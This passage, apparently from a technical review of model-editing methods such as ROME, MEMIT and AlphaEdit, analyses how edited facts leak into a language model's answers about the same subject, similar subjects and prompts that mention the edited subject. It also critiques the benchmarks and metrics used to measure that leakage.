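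They combined CounterFact with a second collection of false facts, taken from Wikidata, which supplies questions about the subject's other attributes. This gave them 1,683 edits. GPT-4 then judged whether the relation in each test question was related to the edited one, and they removed the related cases. One of their examples changes the citizenship of the German chemist Carl Bosch to Canadian. His birthplace might reasonably change as a result, so a question about it doesn't belong in the test, but "The gender of Carl Bosch is" does. As in RippleEdits, the relation comes before the name.

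After ROME edits to GPT-J, the edited object received an average probability of 48.4 per cent on these unrelated questions. The correct answer received 3.3 per cent, down from 8.8 before the edit. In the example, this would mean the model gives "Canada" about an even chance of being Carl Bosch's gender. The low starting value shows that GPT-J often gave some other continuation a higher probability even before the edit, so the correct answer's fall is less informative than the edited object's rise. The same edits hardly affected other subjects, with the model's score on neighbourhood prompts going from 82 to about 80 per cent.

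Wang and colleagues also report how often the correct answer was more probable than the edited object.

| Model | Before editing | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 85.7 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 94.9 | 34.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 |

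(The paper prints a second MEMIT result for GPT-J, 17.4, in a row that is identical to the one for Llama 3 and looks like a copying error. The table here uses the other value.)

Every model lost more than half of its score, and there is no sign that larger models do better. MEMIT did less damage than ROME in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but more in the larger Llama models. The researchers link much of the failure to attention heads in later layers that focus too heavily on the edited subject's name.

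The same model showed less damage on another benchmark. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINE-KED, which asks about attributes of the edited subject at three levels of similarity to the edited relation. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 80.9 on these questions before any edit, 53.0 after ROME, 61.5 after MEMIT and 65.6 after AlphaEdit. The edits worked in at least 98 per cent of cases, so weak edits don't explain the milder damage. The two benchmarks edit different facts and ask different questions, and ROME's scores of 29.4 and 53.0 show how much the measured damage to other attributes depends on those choices.

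AlphaEdit protects ordinary keys better than MEMIT does, but its projection can't protect a fact that shares the edited key. If the key account is right, AlphaEdit should therefore have no consistent advantage on the subject's other attributes. The results are consistent with this. AlphaEdit did somewhat better than MEMIT in Llama 3 but worse in GPT-J (57.2 against 59.7) and GPT-2 XL (46.4 against 49.6).

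The figures don't support any simple rule about which relations are safe, including the rule that those closest in meaning to the edited one suffer most. In Llama 3, ROME's scores fall as similarity rises, from 56.8 to 50.7 to 47.8, but MEMIT does worst at the middle level (64.6, 54.9, 62.6), and so does AlphaEdit. The levels also differ in more than similarity. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the easy level with questions about a person's children and awards, and the hard level with questions about a country's capital and head of state.

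### Two edits to one subject

If all of a subject's facts share one key, an editing method should have trouble changing two of them. CounterFact is poorly suited to testing this because it has only 1.1 edits per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore built S²RKE, a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each.

One study applied six editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, and compared a series of edits about one subject with an equally long series about different subjects. The three locate-then-edit methods, ROME, MEMIT and PMET, did much worse when the subject stayed the same. Fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that adjusts individual neurons showed little difference, but they worked less well to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. A second experiment with the locate-then-edit methods varied only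 whether the last edit in the series had the same subject as the first. When it did, the first edit's score was much lower, so the later edit was damaging the earlier one.

The update formula shows why this can happen. After the first edit, the layer returns v₁ for the key kₑ. The second ROME edit makes it return exactly v₂ for the same key, so the first fact survives only if v₂ also contains what the first answer needed. The search for v₂ may preserve some of this, since MEMIT, for example, looks for a change to add to the current representation. But neither ROME's nor MEMIT's objective includes the first fact.

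To check whether the keys were responsible, Duan and colleagues made pairs of MEMIT edits in GPT-J and compared the cosine similarity of the two keys with the first edit's success. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine similarity was close to 1 and the first edit failed far more often. This fits the explanation, but same-subject pairs may also differ from other pairs in ways unrelated to the keys.

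Dong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the key. They kept the subject and the facts the same and changed only the sentence form, which raised the average distance between keys from 0 to about 10. MEMIT's success then fell less as they added more edits about John Smith. It fell almost not at all when the edits had different subjects and the distance was about 25. So even a modest distance between keys reduces the conflict between edits about the same person.

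Their experiments used MEMIT's batch mode, which writes all the edits at once, and here one can work out the conflict in detail. Suppose that n edits share the key k and ask for changes r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in its value. MEMIT's formula for a single layer then gives

Δk = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) · a / (1 + na), with a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

When a is large, this is close to the average of the requested changes. With two edits, each gets half of its own requested change plus half of the other's. With ten, each gets a tenth of its own. Dong and colleagues found that MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two edits about one subject and was below 50 per cent with ten.

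With 100 edits, each about a different subject, MEMIT succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of cases in four models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes, GPT-J and Llama 3). When all 100 edits were about John Smith, it succeeded in 27 to 38 per cent. Fine-tuning on Llama 3 succeeded in 73 per cent of cases with different subjects and 67 per cent with John Smith alone. Fine-tuning also has to work with a shared key at the name, but it doesn't set a separate target value for each fact in advance, so it has no targets to average.

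### One value for several facts

The solution that Dong and colleagues propose, MEMIT-Merge, leaves the key as it is. It groups the edits by subject and looks for a single value v that makes all the new answers probable together:

v = argmin Σⱼ −log Pᵥ(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

The sum runs over all the edits about subject s, and oⱼ is the new object for relation rⱼ. Every edit then has the same target change in value, so averaging leaves that change intact and no longer does any harm.

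MEMIT-Merge's success rate stayed above 90 per cent in batches where MEMIT's had fallen to around 50. With all 100 facts about John Smith, MEMIT-Merge scored between 51 and 71 per cent in the four models. Some of that success may not be due to the edits, because several methods that clearly failed the same test still scored about 25 per cent. There is also a limit to how many facts a single vector can hold. But the result for small batches shows that a single key and value can produce different answers to different questions about the same subject, so the later layers must be combining the value with the relation in the prompt.

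Joint values tolerate less noise than values that hold one edited fact. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the optimised values in Qwen2.5-7B and measured how large the noise could become before fewer than 90 per cent of the answers were right. The limit was 92.9 on average for a value that held one edited fact and 23.3 for a joint value. The edited models still gave the new answers to the sentences used for editing, but they often failed when a user asked for the same fact in a question or an instruction, where the key is slightly different.

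### Why many attributes survive

The figure of 92.9 also suggests how an untouched attribute might survive an edit to its own key. A value can move a long way in most directions without changing a particular answer, because the later layers use only some directions to answer that question.

The linear readout from the worked example can be extended to cover this. Let the vector g describe how later layers convert a change in value into a score for the edited object relative to the correct answer, and let g differ from one relation to another. If r is the edited relation and r′ is the one in the test prompt, the edit shifts the scores on the test prompt by

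p · q · (the shift on the edited prompt), with q = (g_r′ · δ) / (g_r · δ)

The new factor q measures how much of the change in value carries over to the other relation. Suppose the edit raises "English" by 10 on the prompt about Darrieux's mother tongue, and "actress" leads "English" by 4 on the prompt about her profession. If p is 1 and q is 0.1, "English" rises by only 1 on the profession prompt, so the model still answers "actress". If q is 0.6, it rises by 6 and overtakes "actress". The earlier example could leave q out because the relation stays the same for a neighbour such as Montesquieu. Here p hardly varies, so q has to account for most of the differences between attributes.

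Nobody has measured q in this form, but Liu and colleagues measured something related. For pairs of edits to the same subject, they computed the gradient of each edit's loss with respect to the value, which is the direction in which a small change would affect that answer most. They scored the conflict between the two gradients as 1 minus their cosine. The average scores were between 0.92 and 0.96, which correspond to cosines of about 0.04 to 0.08. The gradients were almost at right angles, so a small step that helps one edit has little effect on the other.

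The researchers use this to explain why joint values are fragile, since a single vector has to satisfy many unrelated requirements. The same measurement suggests that the attributes that survive may be protected by the value rather than the key. This is an inference that Liu and colleagues didn't test.

These scores are limited evidence. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the scores don't show that the model has organised its knowledge by relation. Gradients describe small steps, while an edit has to make a very improbable answer the most probable one. The measurement also compares different target words. For Darrieux, it might compare the direction that makes "English" more probable as her mother tongue with the direction that makes "politician" more probable as her profession. Bleed-over happens when "English" becomes more probable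 on the prompt about her profession, and the gradient for that could be much closer to the gradient for "English" as her mother tongue.

The results from GPT-J suggest that q is often higher than the cosines. If q were as low as the cosines, a shift of 10 would shrink to less than 1 on other relations, and the edited object would rarely be the most likely answer. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, it received 48.4 per cent of the probability.

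The attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues found may explain this. Suppose one of them extracts a person's language from the name regardless of the question. After the edit, it would raise the score of "English" on every question about Darrieux, which makes q large. Other heads in the same model respond mainly to the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as countries after "is in the country of". On a question about her profession, these would favour professions over languages. The model adds both contributions to get the final scores, so whether it still answers "actress" would depend on which is larger. Chughtai and colleagues studied unedited models, so this explanation is a conjecture. Cao and colleagues did compare models before and after editing, but on the edited facts themselves. They found that attention in the middle and later layers contributed most of the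 new object's gain, and one would expect q to be decided in those layers.

More direct evidence comes from an editor that changes the value and keeps the key. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to split the subject's representation into a part that the edited relation needs and a part that serves the subject's other facts. Their method, DiKE, searches for the new value by changing only the first part. It then multiplies MEMIT's update by a matrix:

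Δ_DiKE = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

W₃ is the matrix in the trained network that extracts the second part of the subject's representation, and I is the identity matrix. The factor shrinks the update in the directions that W₃ responds to and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. It multiplies MEMIT's update from the left, so it acts on the layer's output and not on how the layer responds to a key. For every other prompt, p is therefore the same for DiKE as for MEMIT in any given layer.

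If the account based on keys were complete, this change would not affect the subject's other attributes. In Llama 3, DiKE raised the FINE-KED score from MEMIT's 61.5 to 70.6, recovering nearly half of MEMIT's loss from the original 80.9. The edits were no weaker, since 99.1 per cent of them took hold, compared with 98.7 per cent for MEMIT. Unless the two methods also differed in the layers they edited, the improvement must come from the value. Much of the gain disappeared when the whole representation was edited directly, without the split. In GPT-J, the score rose from 59.7 to 71.3, still 16 points below the unedited model's.

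## Changes to similar subjects

A question about Montesquieu's mother tongue uses the same relation as an edit to Danielle Darrieux's, so q should be close to 1. The damage should then depend mainly on p, the fraction of the edit that reaches Montesquieu's key. If shared keys cause bleed-over, it should therefore be easiest to see in similar subjects. The standard test finds little damage there, but it is weak because its neighbours aren't chosen by their keys and it records only one kind of change. The few experiments with closer subjects have found bleed-over that this test would miss or understate.

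### How CounterFact chooses neighbours

Meng and colleagues generated CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts automatically. Each record starts from a true fact, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). They queried Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and object, which here might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. They then inserted these subjects into sentence templates for the relation and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. A neighbourhood prompt can therefore use different wording from the edit. For example, "The native language of Montesquieu is" can test an edit made with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".

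The specificity score quoted in earlier sections is called the Neighbourhood Score. It is the share of these prompts on which the original object stays more probable than the edited one.

CounterFact chooses neighbours using only the relation and the original object, so all the edited subjects who are native French speakers get their neighbours from the same pool. The 21,919 records share 82,650 different neighbourhood prompts, and each prompt appears in two or three records on average. Darrieux's neighbours can include an eighteenth-century philosopher and a politician, because the procedure does not favour other film actresses.

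Meng and colleagues assume that these neighbours lie close to the edited subject inside the model. As support, they point out that edits do more damage on neighbourhood prompts than on random facts. ROME left GPT-2 XL's accuracy on zsRE's random facts unchanged at 24.2 per cent but lowered its Neighbourhood Score from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent.

This difference could also arise because a neighbourhood prompt asks for the same type of answer as the edit, so even a small leak of "English" competes directly with "French". If a random question asks who directed a film, the same leak would have to make a language more probable than a person's name to change the answer. Neighbours' answers may therefore be more likely to change because q is high, even if their keys are no closer than those of random subjects. The two benchmarks also score answers differently. zsRE requires the right answer to be the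 most probable one, while CounterFact only compares two candidates.

A shared mother tongue is also little reason to expect two subjects' keys to be close together. Darrieux's key may reflect many other things about her, including her sex, profession and era, and Montesquieu differs from her in all three.

### Scores before and after editing

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made CounterFact edits one at a time and tested the model after each. GPT-J's Neighbourhood Score was 0.83 before editing, 0.79 after ROME and 0.82 after MEMIT. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer models after a single batch of 2,000 edits. The table gives both sets of results in per cent.

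| Model | Edits in the model when tested | Before editing | After ROME | After MEMIT | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 78 | 76 | 77 | – |
| GPT-J | 1 | 83 | 79 | 82 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 2,000 | 77.8 | – | 73.3 | – |
| Llama 3 (8 billion, instruction-tuned) | 2,000 | 89.3 | – | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion, instruction-tuned) | 2,000 | 85.8 | – | 73.8 | – |

A single edit causes small losses in accuracy on similar subjects. After a ROME edit, GPT-J answers about 4 fewer prompts correctly in every 100. Wang and colleagues found far more damage to answers about the edited subject's other attributes.

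The results for 2,000 edits aren't directly comparable with those for a single edit, because each neighbour is subject to the combined side effects of all 2,000. GPT-2 XL appears in both halves of the table, and MEMIT lowered its score by about 1 point with one edit and 4.5 points with 2,000.

MEMIT lowered Llama 3's score by less than 2 points and Qwen2.5's by 12, although both models received 2,000 edits in the same numbered layers. Part of Qwen2.5's drop depends on MEMIT's settings. When Liu, Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight that MEMIT gives to old associations by ten, Qwen2.5's score rose to 81.1. For a single edit, a larger weight shrinks the whole change without affecting p, so the score might have risen only because the edits were weaker.

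### What the score leaves out

Very different patterns of leakage can produce a small fall in the score. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an edit raises "English" relative to "French" by 10 logits for Darrieux. Suppose also that, among the neighbours the model gets right, the lead of "French" over "English" is spread evenly between 0 and 8 logits. If p is the same for all these neighbours, the edit flips every answer with a lead below 10p, which is a fraction 10p/8 of the correct answers. GPT-J's score fell from 83 to 79, a loss of about 5 per cent of its correct answers, so a p of about 0.04 would be enough to produce the fall.

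The same fall would occur if p were zero for 19 neighbours in 20 and close to 1 for the other. The edit would then badly damage answers about a few French speakers whose keys are close to Darrieux's, rather than slightly affect answers about all of them. This pattern is likely if only a few subjects have closely overlapping keys, but an average over ten neighbours doesn't show which pattern occurred.

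The score also ignores every answer other than these two. If the edited model calls Montesquieu a native speaker of Italian, this counts as a success as long as "French" is still more probable than "English". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions, which takes every possible next word into account. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence on neighbourhood prompts was about five times as large after ROME as after MEMIT, while the Neighbourhood Scores were 76 and 77 per cent. (The same researchers built a harder benchmark, CounterFact+, which states the edited fact before each of these prompts.)

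A success also may not mean that the model would answer correctly. Before any edit, the original object was on average only 7 percentage points more probable than the edited one in GPT-J, which suggests that the model often gave most of its probability to other words. In such cases, the score compares two unlikely answers.

An example from Meng and colleagues shows why it can be better to compare an edited model with the unedited one than with the truth. They edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the field of Pierre Curie, a physicist, and then asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model had wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer, and after the ROME edit it still placed him in astronomy and astrophysics. The edit correctly left Millikan's field alone, but a test that required the true answer would have recorded an error both before and after it.

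### Comparing the edited model with the original

Liu, Xu and colleagues extend this idea into a general criticism of how researchers measure specificity. Existing tests rely on a reference answer that the unedited model may never have given. When these tests compare the probabilities of whole answers, the result depends partly on the answer's wording. For example, a model assigns a high probability to "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was. The tests also score each prompt as a success or a failure, although an edit can change the model's predictions by any amount.

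To see how often the reference answers were a problem, the researchers had an unedited Llama 3 model answer 2,000 of CounterFact's specificity questions. GPT-5-nano judged that 51 per cent of the responses agreed with the reference. The Llama model preferred the original object to the edited one on 97.6 per cent of the questions where its answer agreed with the reference, and still did so on 81.2 per cent of those where it disagreed.

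Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute successes like these to biases that have nothing to do with the question. Some may instead reflect partial knowledge. For example, a model that can't say what language an obscure person spoke may still consider French more likely than English because of the person's name. In either case, success on such a prompt is poor evidence that a fact survived the edit, because the model may not have known the fact before the edit.

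The proposed alternative needs no reference answer. It compares the model's predictions at the end of the question before and after editing. One version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other is easier to interpret and measures the overlap between the k most probable next tokens:

overlap = |S_k ∩ S_k′| / k

S_k is the set of the k most probable tokens before editing, and S_k′ is the corresponding set after editing. With k = 1, the average over all prompts is the share of prompts for which the most probable token stayed the same.

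The same edits look much worse on this test. After the 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the Neighbourhood Score fell by only 1.6 points, but the most probable token changed on 23 per cent of prompts. It changed on 37 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in Qwen2.5.

On Llama 3, AlphaEdit disturbed predictions about neighbours more than MEMIT did, although their Neighbourhood Scores were only half a point apart. The most probable token stayed the same on 71.2 per cent of prompts after AlphaEdit and 76.8 per cent after MEMIT, and the divergence was 0.63 after AlphaEdit and 0.43 after MEMIT. AlphaEdit's edits succeeded slightly less often than MEMIT's, so stronger edits don't explain the extra disturbance. AlphaEdit is meant to leave existing associations almost unchanged, but Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that its projection only approximates this.

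They also tested how closely each measure tracks how strongly the editor protects old associations. They varied the weight MEMIT gives these associations from 150 to 1.5 million. In Llama 3, the Neighbourhood Score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, while the share of prompts with an unchanged top token ranged from 74.1 to 95.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that existing measures are insensitive and correlate only weakly with the amount of protection.

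The Neighbourhood Score tracks disturbance better than the conclusion about correlation suggests. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.87 between this score and the amount of disturbance in Llama 3, 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 1.00 in Qwen2.5. The weakest value reported for Llama 3 on CounterFact, 0.20, belongs to a different measure, which requires the model to produce the reference answer exactly. In Qwen2.5, the Neighbourhood Score also moved by about 17 points over the same range of weights. So the score generally ranks the settings correctly, but in Llama 3 it varies too little between them to be of much use.

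The new test has its own weaknesses. It treats a change from "French" to "English" the same as a change from "French" to "the", which might begin an equally correct sentence. If several words are almost equally probable, a tiny disturbance can change which one comes first. The direction of the change also matters for the question of shared keys, because an edit to Darrieux that leaks to another French speaker should shift the model's prediction towards English in particular. Token overlap can show that the predictions for Montesquieu have changed, but a researcher would still have to check whether they moved towards English.

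### Cheese and iPhones

A more direct approach is to choose neighbours that are obviously close to the edited subject. In an informal experiment, one researcher used ROME to edit GPT-2 so that it would complete a statement about cheese coming from cow's milk with "poop" instead of "milk". He then tested the model on cheddar, feta, gouda and other cheeses. He looked at the log-probabilities of both words, so he could see changes too small to alter the model's answer.

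For cheese itself, the log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, making it about 3,400 times less probable if these are natural logarithms. "Milk" also became less probable for all the other cheeses, and "poop" generally became more probable. In this run, "milk" was still more probable than "poop" for the other cheeses, so the Neighbourhood Score would have shown no damage. With some other wordings of the edit, "poop" became the more probable word.

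A change to cheddar may not count as damage here, because if all cheese came from something other than milk, cheddar should too. But when the researcher edited cheddar alone, the other cheeses changed more than they did after the edit to cheese, and the probability of "milk" fell further for cheese than for cheddar itself. A fact about cheddar gives no logical reason for a larger change to cheese in general.

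The formula for p allows for this, since a neighbour with a long key can receive more of the change than the edited subject does. But the log-probabilities also depend on how probable each word was before the edit. If "poop" was already a little more probable for cheese than for cheddar, the same leak would take more probability away from "milk". The experiment didn't measure keys, so either explanation is possible.

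The researcher also tried "fromage", the French word for cheese. After the edit to cheese, the model's text about fromage showed no sign of the new fact, even when other text came before the word. This result seems to be based on reading the model's output, so the probabilities may still have shifted without changing the most likely word, as they did in the tests on other cheeses.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), Liu, Si and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B to give Elon Musk as the person who released the iPhone 16, then asked it who released the iPhone 11. After an edit with MEMIT-Merge, the model named Musk's company Tesla. After one with RoSE, the researchers' own method, it named Musk himself, identifying him as Tesla's chief executive. The cosine between the keys for the two phones was about 0.5, compared with an average of 0.04 between keys for different subjects.

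RoSE uses the identity matrix in place of C, so its leak depends on the raw keys, without whitening. For a single edit with this update,

p = cos(kₑ, kⱼ) × |kⱼ| / |kₑ|

If the two keys are about equally long, the iPhone 11 receives about half of the change intended for the iPhone 16. In the earlier example, where the edit shifts the scores by 10 and the right answer leads by 4, the resulting shift of about 5 would flip the answer. At the average cosine of 0.04, the shift would be only 0.4. The case fits the key-based explanation well. For MEMIT-Merge, the relevant figure is the whitened similarity, which may be higher or lower than 0.5.

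Even so, this is only one pair of subjects, and the relation connects them. Someone who believed that Musk had released the iPhone 16 might infer that he had taken over Apple. That wouldn't make him responsible for a phone released five years earlier, but a language model might complete the pattern anyway. Asking about a fact that already differs between the two phones, such as their release dates, would be a cleaner test.

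### Shared wording or shared meaning

"iPhone 16" and "iPhone 11" have similar wording and refer to similar things, so we can't tell from this case which similarity made their keys close. The explanation based on keys doesn't depend on which it was, since p depends only on the two vectors and C. But knowing would help predict which subjects an edit will damage. Researchers should look for unwanted changes among subjects with similar names if wording matters most, or among subjects of the same kind if meaning does.

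Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied the effect of wording on a larger scale. They used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, then asked about subjects that the edits were not meant to affect, using two kinds of prompts. They made the lexically similar prompts by replacing the subject of the edit prompt, which for the Darrieux edit would give "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is". For the lexically dissimilar prompts, GPT-5.2-mini rewrote the question. It had to keep the subject's name unchanged and avoid the other content words of the edit prompt, which might produce "Montesquieu grew up speaking".

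The researchers compared the edited model's predictions with those of the original model at the point where the answer should begin.

| Change after 2,000 edits | Similar wording | Dissimilar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, top 20 tokens | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Total variation, top 20 tokens | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| An edited object for the relation in the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
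| An edited object for the relation in the top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, and total variation is the share of probability that moved from some tokens to others. Both measures here cover only the tokens that ranked in the top 20 before or after editing.

Similar wording made the disturbance worse on every measure, but most of the disturbance occurred even with dissimilar wording. The model's first choice changed on almost half of the prompts with dissimilar wording, and similar wording added about 7 percentage points. The edited objects were almost equally rare among the 20 most probable tokens with either wording, and a clear difference appeared only further down the ranking. Much of the extra disturbance therefore doesn't seem to come from the edited objects replacing the old answers.

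The figures also accumulate over many edits. CounterFact has about 34 relations, so a random sample of 2,000 edits would contain about 60 for each. A prompt in the similar group can therefore share its wording with dozens of edits, and the 7 points are the combined effect of all of them.

Some of the gap may come from the prompts themselves. An edit more easily changes answers the original model was unsure of, and the two groups may have differed in how unsure the model was before any edit. The instructions also told GPT-5.2-mini to end each rewritten prompt with a space. Unless the researchers removed that space before testing, it could have changed how the model split the next word into tokens.

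The experiment's largest limitation for the question of keys is that it varied the wording of the relation but not the names of the edited subject and its neighbour. It therefore can't show whether an edit to one subject changes answers about another because their names look alike.

The wording of the relation could still affect the result. Dong and colleagues found that wording placed before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is", can move the key considerably. Using the same words as the edit prompt might therefore bring Montesquieu's key closer to Darrieux's and increase p.

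The other possibility involves q. The editor searches for a value that makes the new answer probable after the edit prompt, so the later layers may respond to that value most strongly when the same words appear again. This would produce more leakage even if the subjects' keys were equally far apart in both groups. Rizwan and colleagues found related evidence when they compared the model's internal representation of an edit prompt with those of a paraphrase and of the same prompt about a different subject. The prompt about the different subject was often closer than the paraphrase, especially in the middle layers. They measured representations of whole sentences, either averaged over all tokens or read at the last one, so these results don't directly describe the keys that editors use.

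The cheese experiment is more informative about names. "Cheese", "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda" are different words, but an edit to one affected the others. If this result holds up, the leak doesn't require similar names. The result for "fromage" suggests that a shared meaning isn't always enough to cause the leak, at least in GPT-2. This small model learned mostly from English text, so it may represent the French word poorly. The leak may instead depend on whether GPT-2 encountered the subjects in similar contexts, as it usually does with words that have similar meanings.

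These cases are too few to support a general rule. They come from different models and editors, and only the iPhone case includes a measurement of the keys. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, researchers would need many pairs of names that share one without the other. The actor Denzel Washington and the state of Washington share a word but little else, while Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are two names for the same man. Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky would not work as a pair because they share a native language and a country as well as having similar names. For each pair, researchers would need to edit a fact about one subject and measure how much the scores change for the other, because counting only changed answers would again miss most of the small effects.

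## Changes triggered by naming the edited subject elsewhere in the prompt

The test prompts in the last two sections each named only the subject they asked about. Ordinary text mentions several subjects, and an edit does much more damage when the edited subject is one of them. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers call such failures "loud facts".

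After an edit to a fact about the Louvre, naming the Louvre in a prompt can change the model's answer about Obama, even if the two subjects' keys don't overlap. The changed value can enter at the Louvre's name, and attention can carry it to the answer about Obama.

### CounterFact+

To measure the problem, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edit statement before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For example, a test of the Darrieux edit becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still "French", and the Neighbourhood Score counts how often "French" is more probable than "English", as before.

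The added sentence can cause errors even in an unedited model, because it contains the word "English", so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues ran the unedited model on the same prompts as a control. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models give a higher probability, often 10 to 100 times higher, to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, and CounterFact+ uses false statements.

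They also added the measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence that the previous section mentioned. For each prompt it is

NKL = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, P is the unedited model's prediction for the next token and P* is the edited model's. It is zero if the two predictions are identical. Both models receive the same prompt, so copying that affects them equally does not add to the divergence.

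These are the results for GPT-J, with the divergence in millionths. Constrained fine-tuning trains a single layer and limits how much each weight can change.

| Model | Score without the statement | Score with it | NKL without the statement | NKL with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 18 |
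| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The statement lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points. It lowers the score by 46 points after a ROME edit and 42 after a MEMIT edit, so the edit accounts for more than half of each drop. After fine-tuning, the drop is only 5 points larger than the unedited model's, but fine-tuned edits also carry over less well to paraphrases.

Without the statement, ROME lowers the score by only 4 points. The edit's effect through Montesquieu's own key is therefore too small to explain the result, and most of the extra damage must come from the statement.

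The divergence follows the same pattern, rising about fivefold after ROME and elevenfold after MEMIT. With the statement in place, the unedited model made the right answer on average 11 percentage points more probable than the edited object, while after ROME it was 12 points less probable. A divergence of 18 millionths is far too small for a change of that size. The code may have averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of adding them up, in which case the true figure would be about 0.9 and the ratios would be unchanged.

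### How the new value reaches an answer about someone else

The CounterFact+ prompt begins with Darrieux's name, as the edit prompt does, so her key is the edited key or very close to it. This makes p about 1, and the edited layer adds nearly the whole change in value. The altered representation stays at the last token of her name while the model processes the rest of the prompt. Montesquieu's name produces its own key, for which p may be zero. But when the model predicts a language at the end of the prompt, its attention heads can draw on every earlier token, including Darrieux's name.

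A head's output at the last token of the prompt is a weighted sum over all the tokens t:

Σₜ αₜ M hₜ

Here hₜ is the representation at token t (normalised, as it enters the layer), M is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and the attention weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. Each weight depends on how well hₜ matches what the head responds to. Let h be the representation at the last token of Darrieux's name before the edit and h + d the representation after it. The edit can also change the attention weight on that token, from α to α′. Its contribution to the head's output then changes by

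α′M(h + d) − αMh = αMd + (α′ − α)M(h + d)

The first term is the new content with the old attention weight. The second comes from the change in that weight, which Wang and colleagues call attention drift. Because the weights sum to 1, extra attention to Darrieux also leaves less for Montesquieu and the rest of the question.

Suppose Darrieux's altered representation would raise "English" by 15 logits relative to "French" if a head gave it all of its attention. At an attention weight of 0.1, it contributes 1.5 logits, which isn't enough to overcome a 4-logit lead for "French". If the edit raises the weight to 0.4, the contribution becomes 6 logits and the answer changes to "English".

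ROME's search for a value does nothing to prevent this, because none of its prompts mention Darrieux before a question about someone else. A value can therefore score very well in the search even if it draws attention to her name regardless of the question.

### Locating the drift

For their Distract Neighborhood task, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of prompt as CounterFact+ on the edits from their Relation task, leaving out neighbours too closely related to the edited subject. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the edited object an average probability of 24.9 per cent and the right answer 10.5 per cent.

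To find where the error arises, they ran the edited model on these prompts and stored its internal outputs. They then ran the unedited model and inserted the stored outputs at one token, in six neighbouring layers at a time. If this makes the right answer less probable, the inserted outputs contribute to the error. The full edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Inserting MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and inserting attention outputs at the last token of the prompt, in the middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.74. These two figures add up to more than the total, which makes sense if they measure successive stages of one process, in which the edited MLP writes the new value at the subject's name and attention later moves it to the end of the prompt.

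The researchers next compared attention weights before and after editing. The more a prompt's weights had changed, the more probable the edited object tended to be, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.55 when they looked only at attention to the last token of the edited subject and took the head with the largest change in each layer. Summing the changes over all heads gave 0.43. This suggests that a few heads with large changes matter most, though the differences between these correlations are small.

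Patching gives stronger evidence because it changes the attention directly. Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. In the middle and upper layers, this raised the right answer's probability by 28.6 per cent on the Distract Neighborhood task and cut the edited object's by 54.0 per cent. Applied to the averages above, these changes would bring the right answer's probability to about 13.4 per cent, close to the unedited model's 13.8, and the edited object's to about 11.5. Restoring only the attention from the last token of the prompt to the last token of the subject worked nearly as well as restoring all the attention weights.

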